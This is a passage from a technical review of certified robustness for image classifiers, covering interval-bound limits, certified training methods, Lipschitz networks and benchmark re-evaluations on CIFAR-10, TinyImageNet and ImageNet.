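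Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns all possible inputs while their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, so the measurements do not prove that a perfect classifier exists for new photographs. They expect any close pairs to be too rare to matter on the test sets.

### Why training may miss such a classifier

The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of cats. Replacing the full class with those images gives an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which can misclassify images. The table shows that test images lie far from training images of other classes, but a test image of a cat may lie even further from the nearest training image of a cat.

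A neural network still has to generalise from its training images, even though it does not have to compare images pixel by pixel. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of CIFAR-10 training images and 83.5% of test images correctly. Under a ten-step PGD attack, it classified 93.5% and 43.5% correctly. Its output changed about a sixteenth as fast near test images as an ordinary network's, so a lack of smoothness was not the only problem.

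They then added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to improve generalisation. For one version of TRADES, this raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. For plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve accuracy under attack. These results give only modest support to their view that poor generalisation causes the trade-off, since clean accuracy in both cases remained far below the ordinary network's 93.8%.

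Computing time may be another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues note that minimising the number of errors is NP-hard in general, even without an attacker, which is why training uses a substitute loss. Yang and colleagues cite a problem constructed by Bubeck and colleagues in which a robust, accurate classifier exists but takes far more computation to find than one that is only accurate.

Tsipras and colleagues question whether human vision shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. They point out that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, training that removes these features will lower benchmark accuracy, even though people do not need them.

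### The extra cost of a proof

A network can be robust even if a fast verifier cannot prove it, so requiring a certificate may rule out more networks than requiring robustness alone. The bounds from IBP depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) are equal for every x. For x between 0 and 2, both produce outputs between 0 and 1. IBP finds exactly this range for the second network but gives −1 to 2 for the first.

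Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the set. It follows that for any robust network there is another, with nearly identical outputs, whose robustness interval bound propagation (IBP) can prove wherever the margin is large enough relative to δ.

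This result also shows only that such a network exists. The proof assembles the network from small bumps on a grid, and for CIFAR-10 even a grid that divides the range of each input value in two has 2³⁰⁷² cells. Baader, Mirman and Vechev did not look for the smallest such network or for a way to train one.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a limit of IBP using three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 are labelled negative, and 0 is labelled positive. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, classifies all three robustly at every radius below 1, half the distance between neighbours. For inputs between −ε and ε, its lowest score is 1 − ε. IBP treats the two ReLUs as independent and lets both reach ε at once, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε. It can therefore certify the middle point only at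 radii below 0.5.

Other networks do better, but Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1. Such a network's score would have to be zero at both −1 and 1, but they showed that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the interval bounds include that output on some smaller interval strictly between them. This doesn't contradict the existence theorem, which gives a network for each radius below 1, such as 0.99, but not one network for all radii below 1.

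Mirman and colleagues say their result explains low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is doubtful, because the difficulty arises as the radius approaches the midpoint between classes, and 8/255 is less than a third of the way there by Yang and colleagues' measurements. Another of their theorems applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels lie 2 apart on a line, IBP cannot certify such a network at radius α on 2/α + 5 or more of them (rounding 2/α up). At α = 0.1, this means 25 or more points. The limit does not apply to networks with two hidden layers, according to earlier work that Mirman and colleagues cite. That work also shows that converting an arbitrary network into a form that suits IBP is NP-hard.

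Tighter relaxations enlarge the set of functions for which some network has exact bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared relaxations on piecewise linear functions. With a single input, IBP can be exact for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for every convex function. CROWN-style lines and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for the convex functions, and relaxing all the neurons of a layer together is enough for any piecewise linear function.

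Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that with two inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds on every box for any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y). One such network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y are between 0 and 1, the relaxation's upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. This reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, but the true maximum is 1.

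*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* shows that relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can be exact if the network is first rewritten suitably, which takes only a polynomial number of extra neurons. It also shows that without this rewriting, the error of the best layer-by-layer relaxation can be arbitrarily large.

It is hard to infer from these theorems how much accuracy is lost. They mostly concern exact bounds, whereas a certificate only needs a lower bound above zero, so a moderately loose bound is enough when the margin is large. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the trade-off as still mostly unexplored for deterministic certified training. Its size has to be measured experimentally.

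### From toy distributions to photographs

A single artificial distribution is enough to refute a general claim. Tsipras and colleagues' model refutes the claim that unlimited data must make an accurate classifier robust, and Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model refutes the claim that enough data for accuracy is always enough for robustness. Applying either theorem to photographs would require showing that photographs meet its assumptions. Schmidt and colleagues correctly argue that any more complicated problem that can simulate their Gaussian model inherits its difficulty, but they do not show that photographs can simulate it. Their own model with values of ±1 shows that changing the data can remove the difficulty.

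Separation in CIFAR-10 shows that its own labelled images do not force any errors at 8/255, but it is weak evidence about photographs in general. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from the artificial model with 100 weak features and measured their separation as Yang and colleagues did. The closest two examples with opposite labels would typically be about 2 apart, because with so many features at least one nearly always differs a lot. The largest radius without overlap would then be about 1, well above the attacker's 0.4. The sample would pass the separation test, even though the theorem guarantees a severe conflict on new examples.

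Progress in training has shown that at least part of the accuracy loss in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network was avoidable. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is more accurate than that network both on unchanged images and under attack. None of these theorems determines how much of the remaining accuracy gap between this model and the best ordinary model is also avoidable.

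## Experiments on training networks to be certifiable

A verifier can certify very few images on an ordinarily trained network at the usual radii, because nearly every image has an adversarial example. Adversarial training removes many of these examples, but the verifier still fails. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network against PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network classified 88.2% of unchanged images correctly and 73.3% under AutoAttack. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. It certified none on a similar network trained at 8/255. AutoAttack is a strong test, so the first network is probably robust on most of the images it classified correctly under attack, and the verifier fails mainly because its bounds are too loose.

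### What makes a network hard to bound

In an invented example, a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 chosen at random. If the inputs are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the output also has a standard deviation of 1, because most of the terms cancel. Interval bounds do not account for this cancellation. If every input can move by r, the output interval extends 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r in each direction. In the first layer, an attacker can move the neuron's output that far. In later layers, the inputs all depend on the same pixels and usually cannot reach their worst values together, yet the interval may still grow tenfold at each layer. Wide intervals leave many ReLUs unstable, and branch and bound may have to split each of them.

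Adversarial training penalises only the points that an attack finds, so nothing in its loss discourages wide intervals. The IBP-R method penalises them by adding a term proportional to u·|l| for every unstable ReLU with input range [l, u]. This product is twice the area of the triangle that relaxes the ReLU. When De Palma trained networks this way at 2/255, the verifier certified 60.8% of the test images on average. Clean accuracy was 79.6%, almost nine percentage points below that of the adversarially trained network.

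### Training on interval bounds

Certified training usually puts the verifier's bounds into the loss. With two classes, the standard loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. An image with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.05. If the verifier's lower bound on the margin is −1, substituting that bound gives a verified loss of 1.31. Training can reduce the verified loss by increasing the margin or by narrowing the interval around it. The true worst-case loss is at least the adversarial loss and at most the verified loss.

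Gowal and colleagues used IBP to compute the bound. According to Kaulen and colleagues, they minimised

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss,

and lowered κ from 1 to 0 during a "ramp-up" phase. In the same phase, they raised ε gradually to its final value. This took hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data, but without it training was unstable. At the full radius, the intervals of an untrained network are so wide that the verified loss says little about which weights to change.

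CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses tighter bounds than IBP alone. Running CROWN for every hidden neuron would take too long at each training step, so the method computes the hidden ranges with IBP and uses CROWN only for the final scores. It still switches gradually to pure IBP bounds during ramp-up. A refinement called loss fusion bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each score difference first.

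Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule in 2021 by changing how training starts. Standard initialisation keeps the typical size of the signals constant from layer to layer, which lets the intervals grow, as in the example of the neuron with 100 inputs. Shi and colleagues' initialisation keeps the growth rate of the intervals constant instead, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Shi and colleagues also added batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training, and a regularisation term for the early epochs. De Palma still uses their initialisation and regularisation. His CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 train for 160 epochs, starting with one on the clean loss, followed by 80 in which ε ramps up.

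### Mixing intervals with attacks

Training with interval bounds alone produces networks that are easy to certify but not very accurate. Newer methods combine the bounds with adversarial attacks, so training doesn't have to keep the intervals as tight.

SABR (Müller et al., 2023) computes intervals for a small box instead of the whole allowed set. It runs PGD to find a harmful point, then places the box around it, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the allowed set. In De Palma's experiments, the box had 1% of the full radius when ε was 2/255 and 70% when ε was 8/255. TAPS instead splits the network, using IBP for the early layers and an attack for the later ones, so that the attack's underestimate partly offsets IBP's overestimate.

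MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues in 2024, simply averages two losses:

α × verified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP combines a verified loss of 2.0 and an adversarial loss of 0.4 into 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.56. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss. De Palma set α for MTL-IBP to 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A weight of 0.004 can still matter because the verified loss grows roughly in proportion to the width of the output intervals and may be very large.

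Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Their certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. But training no longer tracks what the verifier can prove, and users have to find a good α by trial and error.

Mixing improves certified accuracy much more at small radii. In the retuned CIFAR-10 results that Melis and colleagues quote, MTL-IBP raises certified accuracy from 56.0% with pure interval training to 64.4% at 2/255, but only from 35.3% to 35.4% at 8/255. At the larger radius, it mainly raises clean accuracy, from 48.5% to 54.3%.

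### Why loose bounds train better networks

IBP is the loosest of the standard relaxations, yet Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently does worse. This is surprising because a tighter relaxation should give a loss closer to the true worst case and therefore a better network.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this partly to discontinuities in the loss. For example, CROWN's default rule switches the lower line's slope from 0 to 1 when u reaches |l|. If l is −1, the lower line is flat at 0 when u = 0.99 but runs down to −1 when u = 1.01. A tiny change in the weights can therefore suddenly worsen the bound, but gradient descent relies on small steps having small effects. IBP bounds the same ReLU between 0 and u, and these limits have no jumps.

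They also point to sensitivity, which is how much small changes in the weights change the bound, even where it is continuous. The line above an unstable ReLU has slope u/(u − l). If l is −0.01, raising u from 0.01 to 0.03 raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.75. In a deep network, CROWN multiplies many such slopes, and each depends on the weights of all earlier layers. IBP uses no slopes, so its bounds depend on the weights more simply.

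If these explanations are right, a smoother loss should make tight relaxations useful again. Balauca and colleagues found in a 2025 paper, which De Palma cites, that Gaussian smoothing of the loss makes it possible to train with them. Tighter relaxations can also be exact for more functions, so tight bounds are probably a good target that gradient descent has trouble reaching.

IBP's looseness also depends on the network. Mao and colleagues showed that interval training produces networks on which interval bounds are tighter, while other training methods do not. This helps explain why loose bounds do less harm than expected, but not why tighter ones do worse. Making interval bounds tighter requires the network to do without weights whose effects cancel, even where those weights would help it classify unchanged images.

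### Learning from a network that nobody can certify

De Palma tried to recover some of this accuracy with distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. His method, CC-Dist, uses adversarially trained teachers like the network at the start of this section. It trains the student with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between the two networks' last hidden layers.

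On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six training runs. Both gains were larger than the variation between runs. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs. A network can therefore be a good teacher even if it is hard to certify. Ordinary networks made worse teachers, so the student seems to benefit specifically from the teacher's robustness.

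AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, compares the networks' predictions instead. It replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP with a measure of how much the student's prediction on an attacked image differs from the teacher's prediction on the original. With ordinary labels, the student can always reduce its loss by increasing its margin, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "dog" 0.05, the target difference between their scores is ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

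To test the mixture, they trained networks on TinyImageNet with eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but below a certain α it dropped sharply.

Melis and colleagues also compared the two distillation methods in the same software with the same teacher. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of images and CC-Dist 59.8%. That gap probably exaggerates AD-CERT's advantage, because both methods used the settings chosen for AD-CERT. De Palma had reached 64.6% with CC-Dist, using his own settings and teacher. He also tuned those settings on the test images, as is common in this literature, so the published figures are probably somewhat too high.

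### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

All the networks so far need a verifier after training. A Lipschitz-bounded network does not, because its design limits how fast its scores can change, and one run on an image is enough for a certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified ℓ2 radius for a network with Lipschitz constant L as

margin/(L·√2).

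The √2 comes from the smallest change in the scores that erases a margin m, which is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the runner-up by m/2. This moves the list of scores a straight-line distance of m/√2. Changing the input by δ moves the list by at most L·δ, so the decision cannot change until δ reaches m/(L·√2). If L is 1 and the margin is 0.9, the radius is 0.64. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which counts only the largest change in any one score, the divisor is 2L.

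A large margin doesn't certify robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

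Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L for the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. If seven layers each have a constant of 2, L is 128, and a margin of 0.9 certifies a radius of only 0.005. Dividing every matrix by its largest singular value brings L down to 1, but it can also shrink the margin. A direction that each layer shrinks by half will be about a thousandth of its original size after ten layers, and any margin that depends on it will shrink too.

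Orthogonal matrices solve both problems because they preserve all lengths, as a rotation does. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain them:

- A penalty in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality. This is simple but leaves them only approximately orthogonal.
- A formula converts unconstrained parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θᵀ is θ with rows and columns exchanged. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.
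- The optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and takes only steps that keep it orthogonal.

Activation functions also matter. A ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it sets negative values to zero, which discards some of the differences between inputs. Many designs therefore use functions that sort the values within small groups of neurons, which preserves the length of the vector of values. But Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it, can still approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

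Limiting the Lipschitz constant L does not by itself produce useful margins, so training has to encourage them. GloRo, introduced by Leino and colleagues in 2021, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus L·√2·ε. If this class has the highest score, the margin is too small for a certificate. For example, if L is 1 and ε is 0.5, the added amount is 0.71. With scores of 2.1 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog", the artificial class gets 1.91, so the image is certified. If "dog" had 1.5, the artificial class would get 2.21 and the image would not be certified. The network can be trained with the standard loss, because avoiding the artificial class requires a sufficient margin. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large.

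The loss also affects which radii the network does well at. AOL, from 2022, certified 64.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 49.0% at 108/255. BRONet, from 2025, certified more images at the smaller radius (70.6%) but fewer at the larger one (42.5%). AOL's clean accuracy was 71.6%, ten points lower than BRONet's.

### Billion-parameter networks

According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters (adjustable weights), and enlarging them soon stopped helping. Keeping matrices orthogonal also took a lot of computation, especially for convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image. BRONet, for example, has to convert its data to frequencies and back.

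LipNeXt avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. At every training step, it multiplies each matrix W by exp(A), where A is a small matrix chosen so that exp(A) is a rotation. Because A is small, I + A + A²/2 is usually an accurate enough approximation of exp(A). Small errors still build up, so the method restores exact orthogonality after every epoch.

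This allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. In smaller tests on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and accuracy was still rising at the largest width. Adding layers beyond 64 didn't help. Training is fast partly because it uses low-precision numbers, but Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout the process.

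This work has not helped certify transformers, the design behind today's language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so no fixed L holds for every input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Reported accuracies

The table lists published accuracies in percent. "Generated data" means that training included artificial images from a diffusion model.

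| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | Best ordinary network | 99.5 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Adversarially trained teacher (2026) | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2* |
| | SortNet (2022) | 67.7 | – | 56.9 |
| | CC-Dist (2026) | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.6 |
| | AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Most robust on RobustBench | 93.6 | 75.3 | – |
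| | Adversarially trained teacher (2026) | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0* |
| | SortNet (2022) | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |
| | CC-Dist (2026) | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| | AD-CERT (2026) | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Adversarially trained teacher (2026) | 47.2 | 34.2 | 17.4* |
| | SortNet (2022) | 25.7 | – | 18.2 |
| | CC-Dist (2026) | 43.8 | 32.3 | 27.9 |
| | AD-CERT (2026) | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | Cayley (2021) | 74.6 | – | 61.4 |
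| | BRONet (2025) | 81.6 | – | 70.6 |
| | BRONet, generated data (2025) | 87.2 | – | 78.3 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0 | – | 73.2 |
| | LipNeXt, generated data (2026) | 92.7 | – | 81.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | SLL (2023) | 32.1 | – | 23.2 |
| | BRONet (2025) | 41.2 | – | 29.0 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 45.5 | – | 35.0 |
| ImageNet, no attack | Ordinary classifier used for smoothing | 88.6 | – | – |
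| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 49.3 | – | 37.6 |
| | BRONet, generated data (2025) | 52.3 | – | 40.7 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0 | – | 41.2 |

*First 500 test images only.

The SortNet figures come from Melis and colleagues' comparison, and the Cayley, SLL and BRONet figures come from Hu and colleagues' comparison. SABR and MTL-IBP are missing because recent comparisons include retuned results for them.

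The ℓ2 results look much better than the ℓ∞ ones, but they cover far smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, a change within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm about twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. LipNeXt's 81.7% is therefore very weak evidence of robustness at that ℓ∞ radius.

At that ℓ∞ radius, fewer than 1% of test images withstand AutoAttack but cannot be verified for AD-CERT. A perfect verifier would therefore raise certified accuracy by less than one point, so any substantial improvement has to come from training. Compared with its teacher, the CC-Dist network loses 23 points of clean accuracy but only five points under attack, so making it certifiable at 8/255 reduces accuracy mostly on unchanged images. The most robust network on RobustBench is far more accurate on both clean and attacked images, but it has a different architecture, so the gap cannot be attributed to certifiability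 alone.

SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network designed for the ℓ∞ norm, still holds the highest certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, four years after its publication. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, but SortNet does much worse than they do at smaller radii.

### What extra data and scale have changed

On CIFAR-10, generated images have improved ℓ2 certificates more than larger networks have. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points with no increase in its size. Larger networks evidently need the additional images. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to a small dataset. When they used generated data, doubling LipNeXt to 512 million parameters raised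 certified accuracy at every radius they tested, including a gain of 2.5 points at 36/255.

More training data brings diminishing returns, however. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Adversarial training has the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They estimate that getting close to the method's ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

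The benefit of scale on ImageNet looks smaller when the smaller network is trained with generated images. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reaches 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet, with 86 million, is 3.6 points lower without generated images but only half a point lower with them. LipNeXt's main advantage over the BRONet trained with generated images is its clean accuracy, which is almost five points higher. Generated images might improve LipNeXt too, but Hu and colleagues did not use them on ImageNet.

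Scale has made a clearer difference at radius 1. LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network, certified 14.2% of ImageNet images at that radius with 18.8% clean accuracy, while the largest LipNeXt certified 22.4% with 41.0% clean accuracy. The diffusion-based smoothing of Carlini and colleagues had already certified 54.3% in 2022, at its best noise level for that radius. However, each of its statistical certificates requires many thousands of runs of the network, whereas LipNeXt needs only one run per certificate.

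## Repeat studies of reported gains

Papers on certified training usually show progress by comparing a new method's accuracy with figures copied from earlier papers. Those figures were obtained with different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning, so a higher figure does not always mean a better method. Two studies retrained the main interval-based methods under the same conditions, and a third measured how much certified accuracy depends on chance.

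### One code base

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) implemented six certified training methods in the same software and used each to train the same seven-layer network. They checked the results with one verifier, MN-BaB, allowing it up to 1,000 seconds per image. For each method they tried a grid of settings, such as the weight of the verified loss and the strength of regularisation. Mao and Vechev had helped develop some of the newer methods, so they had little reason to favour the old ones.

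Certified accuracy was higher than the published figure in 26 of the 30 combinations of method, dataset and radius. The older methods often gained more, which narrowed the gaps between them and the newer ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best newer method's lead over plain interval training (IBP) fell from 0.47 percentage points of certified accuracy in the original papers to 0.13 in the repeat study. On MNIST at 0.3, the lead fell from 0.52 points to 0.15. At small radii, the best newer method kept most of its lead, which fell from 10.4 points to 8.4 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 8.2 to 7.9 on TinyImageNet at 1/255.

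In the common code, the older CROWN-IBP certified slightly more MNIST images than SABR at a perturbation radius of 0.3, and 22.1% of TinyImageNet images against SABR's 21.0%. These results contradict the claim by Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, that SABR outperformed all existing certified training methods on all common benchmarks, in both clean and certified accuracy.

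Part of the improvement comes from the verifier. The published 52.9% for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 came from an incomplete verifier. The retrained network reached 54.2% with interval bounds alone and 56.0% with MN-BaB, so better verification accounts for more than half of IBP's 3.1-point gain. The choice between good complete verifiers matters much less. MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at this radius.

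Mao and colleagues also found errors in existing code for batch normalisation. In some programs, the batch statistics used to rescale the neurons changed between the attack and the loss calculation, so the attack targeted a slightly different network from the one being trained. The effect of fixing this is hard to separate from the effect of tuning, because the fix allows settings that the old code could not use. They break down the gain in only one case, IBP on MNIST at 0.3, where most of it came from tuning. The published settings gave 93.18% in the new code, compared with the published 93.10%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

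Some of the gains in certified accuracy came with lower clean accuracy. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 63.24% to 64.41%, but clean accuracy fell from 80.11% to 78.82%. The original setting was tuned for the sum of the two, and its sum is still slightly higher (143.35 against 143.23).

### Searching for whole Pareto fronts

Kaulen and colleagues compared methods by their Pareto fronts, the sets of results in which neither standard nor certified accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. They searched for each method's front with multi-objective Bayesian optimisation.

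1. Train networks with ten random settings, and measure the clean and certified accuracy of each.
2. Fit a statistical model to each measure. The model predicts the accuracy of untried settings and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Choose the settings with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, which is the area made up of all pairs of accuracies that some result on the front matches or beats.
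4. Train with those settings, add the result to the data, and repeat.

Suppose the front consists of two networks with clean and certified accuracies of (76, 64) and (80, 62). The area is 76 × 64 + 4 × 62 = 5,112. A new network at (78, 63.5) adds 2 × 1.5 = 3, while one at (75, 61) adds nothing because both existing networks beat it on both measures. So the search rewards filling gaps in the front as well as extending its ends.

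Kaulen and colleagues ran three searches of 100 trials each for every method and benchmark and pooled the results. Each search covered the optimiser, the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the method's own trade-off weights. They excluded networks with extreme trade-offs, such as those with less than 60% clean accuracy or less than 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

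Complete verification of every trial would have taken far too long. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verifying just the final selection took 1,311 hours. The search therefore used a faster proxy for certified accuracy, the share of images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN then ran only on the settings on the resulting front, with near-duplicates removed.

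A proxy is good enough if it ranks settings in the same order as the complete verifier. Across the 12 combinations of method and benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 means the same order. It was at least 0.84 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, where branch and bound certifies many images that CROWN cannot. The search may therefore have discarded good MTL-IBP settings at that radius. These correlations are rough because they cover only settings that already scored well on the proxy, with between two and 13 settings in each group.

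The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets. The last column covers the settings that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their fronts to compare with the common-code results.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Earlier papers | Common code (2024) | Front search (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 52.9 (66.8) | 56.0 (67.5) | 56.0 (69.2) |
| | CROWN-IBP | 54.0 (71.5) | 57.1 (67.6) | 60.9 (76.3) |
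| | SABR | 62.8 (79.2) | 63.6 (77.9) | 64.4 (80.2) |
| | MTL-IBP | 63.2 (80.1) | 64.4 (78.8) | 64.5 (79.9) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 35.0 (48.9) | 35.3 (48.5) | 35.4 (51.0) |
| | CROWN-IBP | 33.4 (46.3) | 32.6 (48.3) | 34.4 (52.5) |
| | SABR | 35.1 (52.4) | 35.3 (52.7) | 34.3 (56.1) |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.4 (53.4) | 35.4 (54.3) | 35.3 (54.2) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 17.9 (25.9) | 19.8 (26.8) | 21.6 (32.1) |
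| | CROWN-IBP | 17.9 (25.6) | 22.1 (28.4) | 22.2 (30.8) |
| | SABR | 20.5 (28.9) | 21.0 (30.6) | 27.4 (42.1) |
| | MTL-IBP | 26.1 (37.6) | 27.7 (36.0) | 30.7 (39.8) |

The settings in earlier papers were clearly under-tuned. CROWN-IBP, one of the older methods, trailed MTL-IBP there by 9.3 points of certified accuracy at 2/255, but by only 3.6 after the search. One reason is that later work had dropped the gradual shift from clean loss to verified loss, which turned out to matter for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. But Kaulen and colleagues also ran CROWN-IBP without loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because it generally did better that way, so tuning may not explain all of its gain.

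The grid search also missed better settings for SABR. On TinyImageNet, the new search raised SABR's certified accuracy by 6.5 points and its clean accuracy by 11.5 points over the common-code result, which puts it well ahead of CROWN-IBP again. Mao and colleagues had mostly kept the published size of SABR's small box and only tried enlarging it, while the new search could also shrink it. A common code base and a systematic grid search evidently don't guarantee a fair ranking.

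There has been little progress at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods certify about 35% of images at best. IBP can now combine 35.1% certified accuracy with 52.6% clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy is less than two points below MTL-IBP's, compared with 4.4 points in the earlier papers. On MNIST at 0.3, plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, at 94.0%. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. In the common-code results at 8/255, 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were certified by none of the six methods, and 2,268 were certified by all six. If the methods' failures were independent, these numbers would be about 766 and 18.

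The newer methods are better at small radii, and MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy on TinyImageNet grew slightly, from 8.2 to 9.1 points. SABR reaches the higher clean accuracy there (42.1%) and MTL-IBP the higher certified accuracy (30.7%). Kaulen and colleagues report the same pattern on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but the evidence is weaker. One SABR network reached 82.0% clean accuracy, about two points more than the MTL-IBP networks in the results table, but MTL-IBP's advantage in certified accuracy was only 0.1 points.

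Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that IBP and CROWN-IBP are the best choice at 8/255 for users who want high clean accuracy, but the settings they tabulate do not show this. SABR reaches 34.3% certified and 56.1% clean accuracy, while the CROWN-IBP setting with the highest clean accuracy reaches 33.8% and 55.1%. Differences this small may not survive retraining. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their fronts with three random seeds, some fell behind others that they had previously matched or beaten. They treat differences of more than 0.5 points as significant, because 0.5 was the largest standard deviation between seeds. This threshold is lenient, because if two equally good methods each had a standard deviation of 0.5, single runs of them would differ by more than 0.5 points about half the time.

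### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

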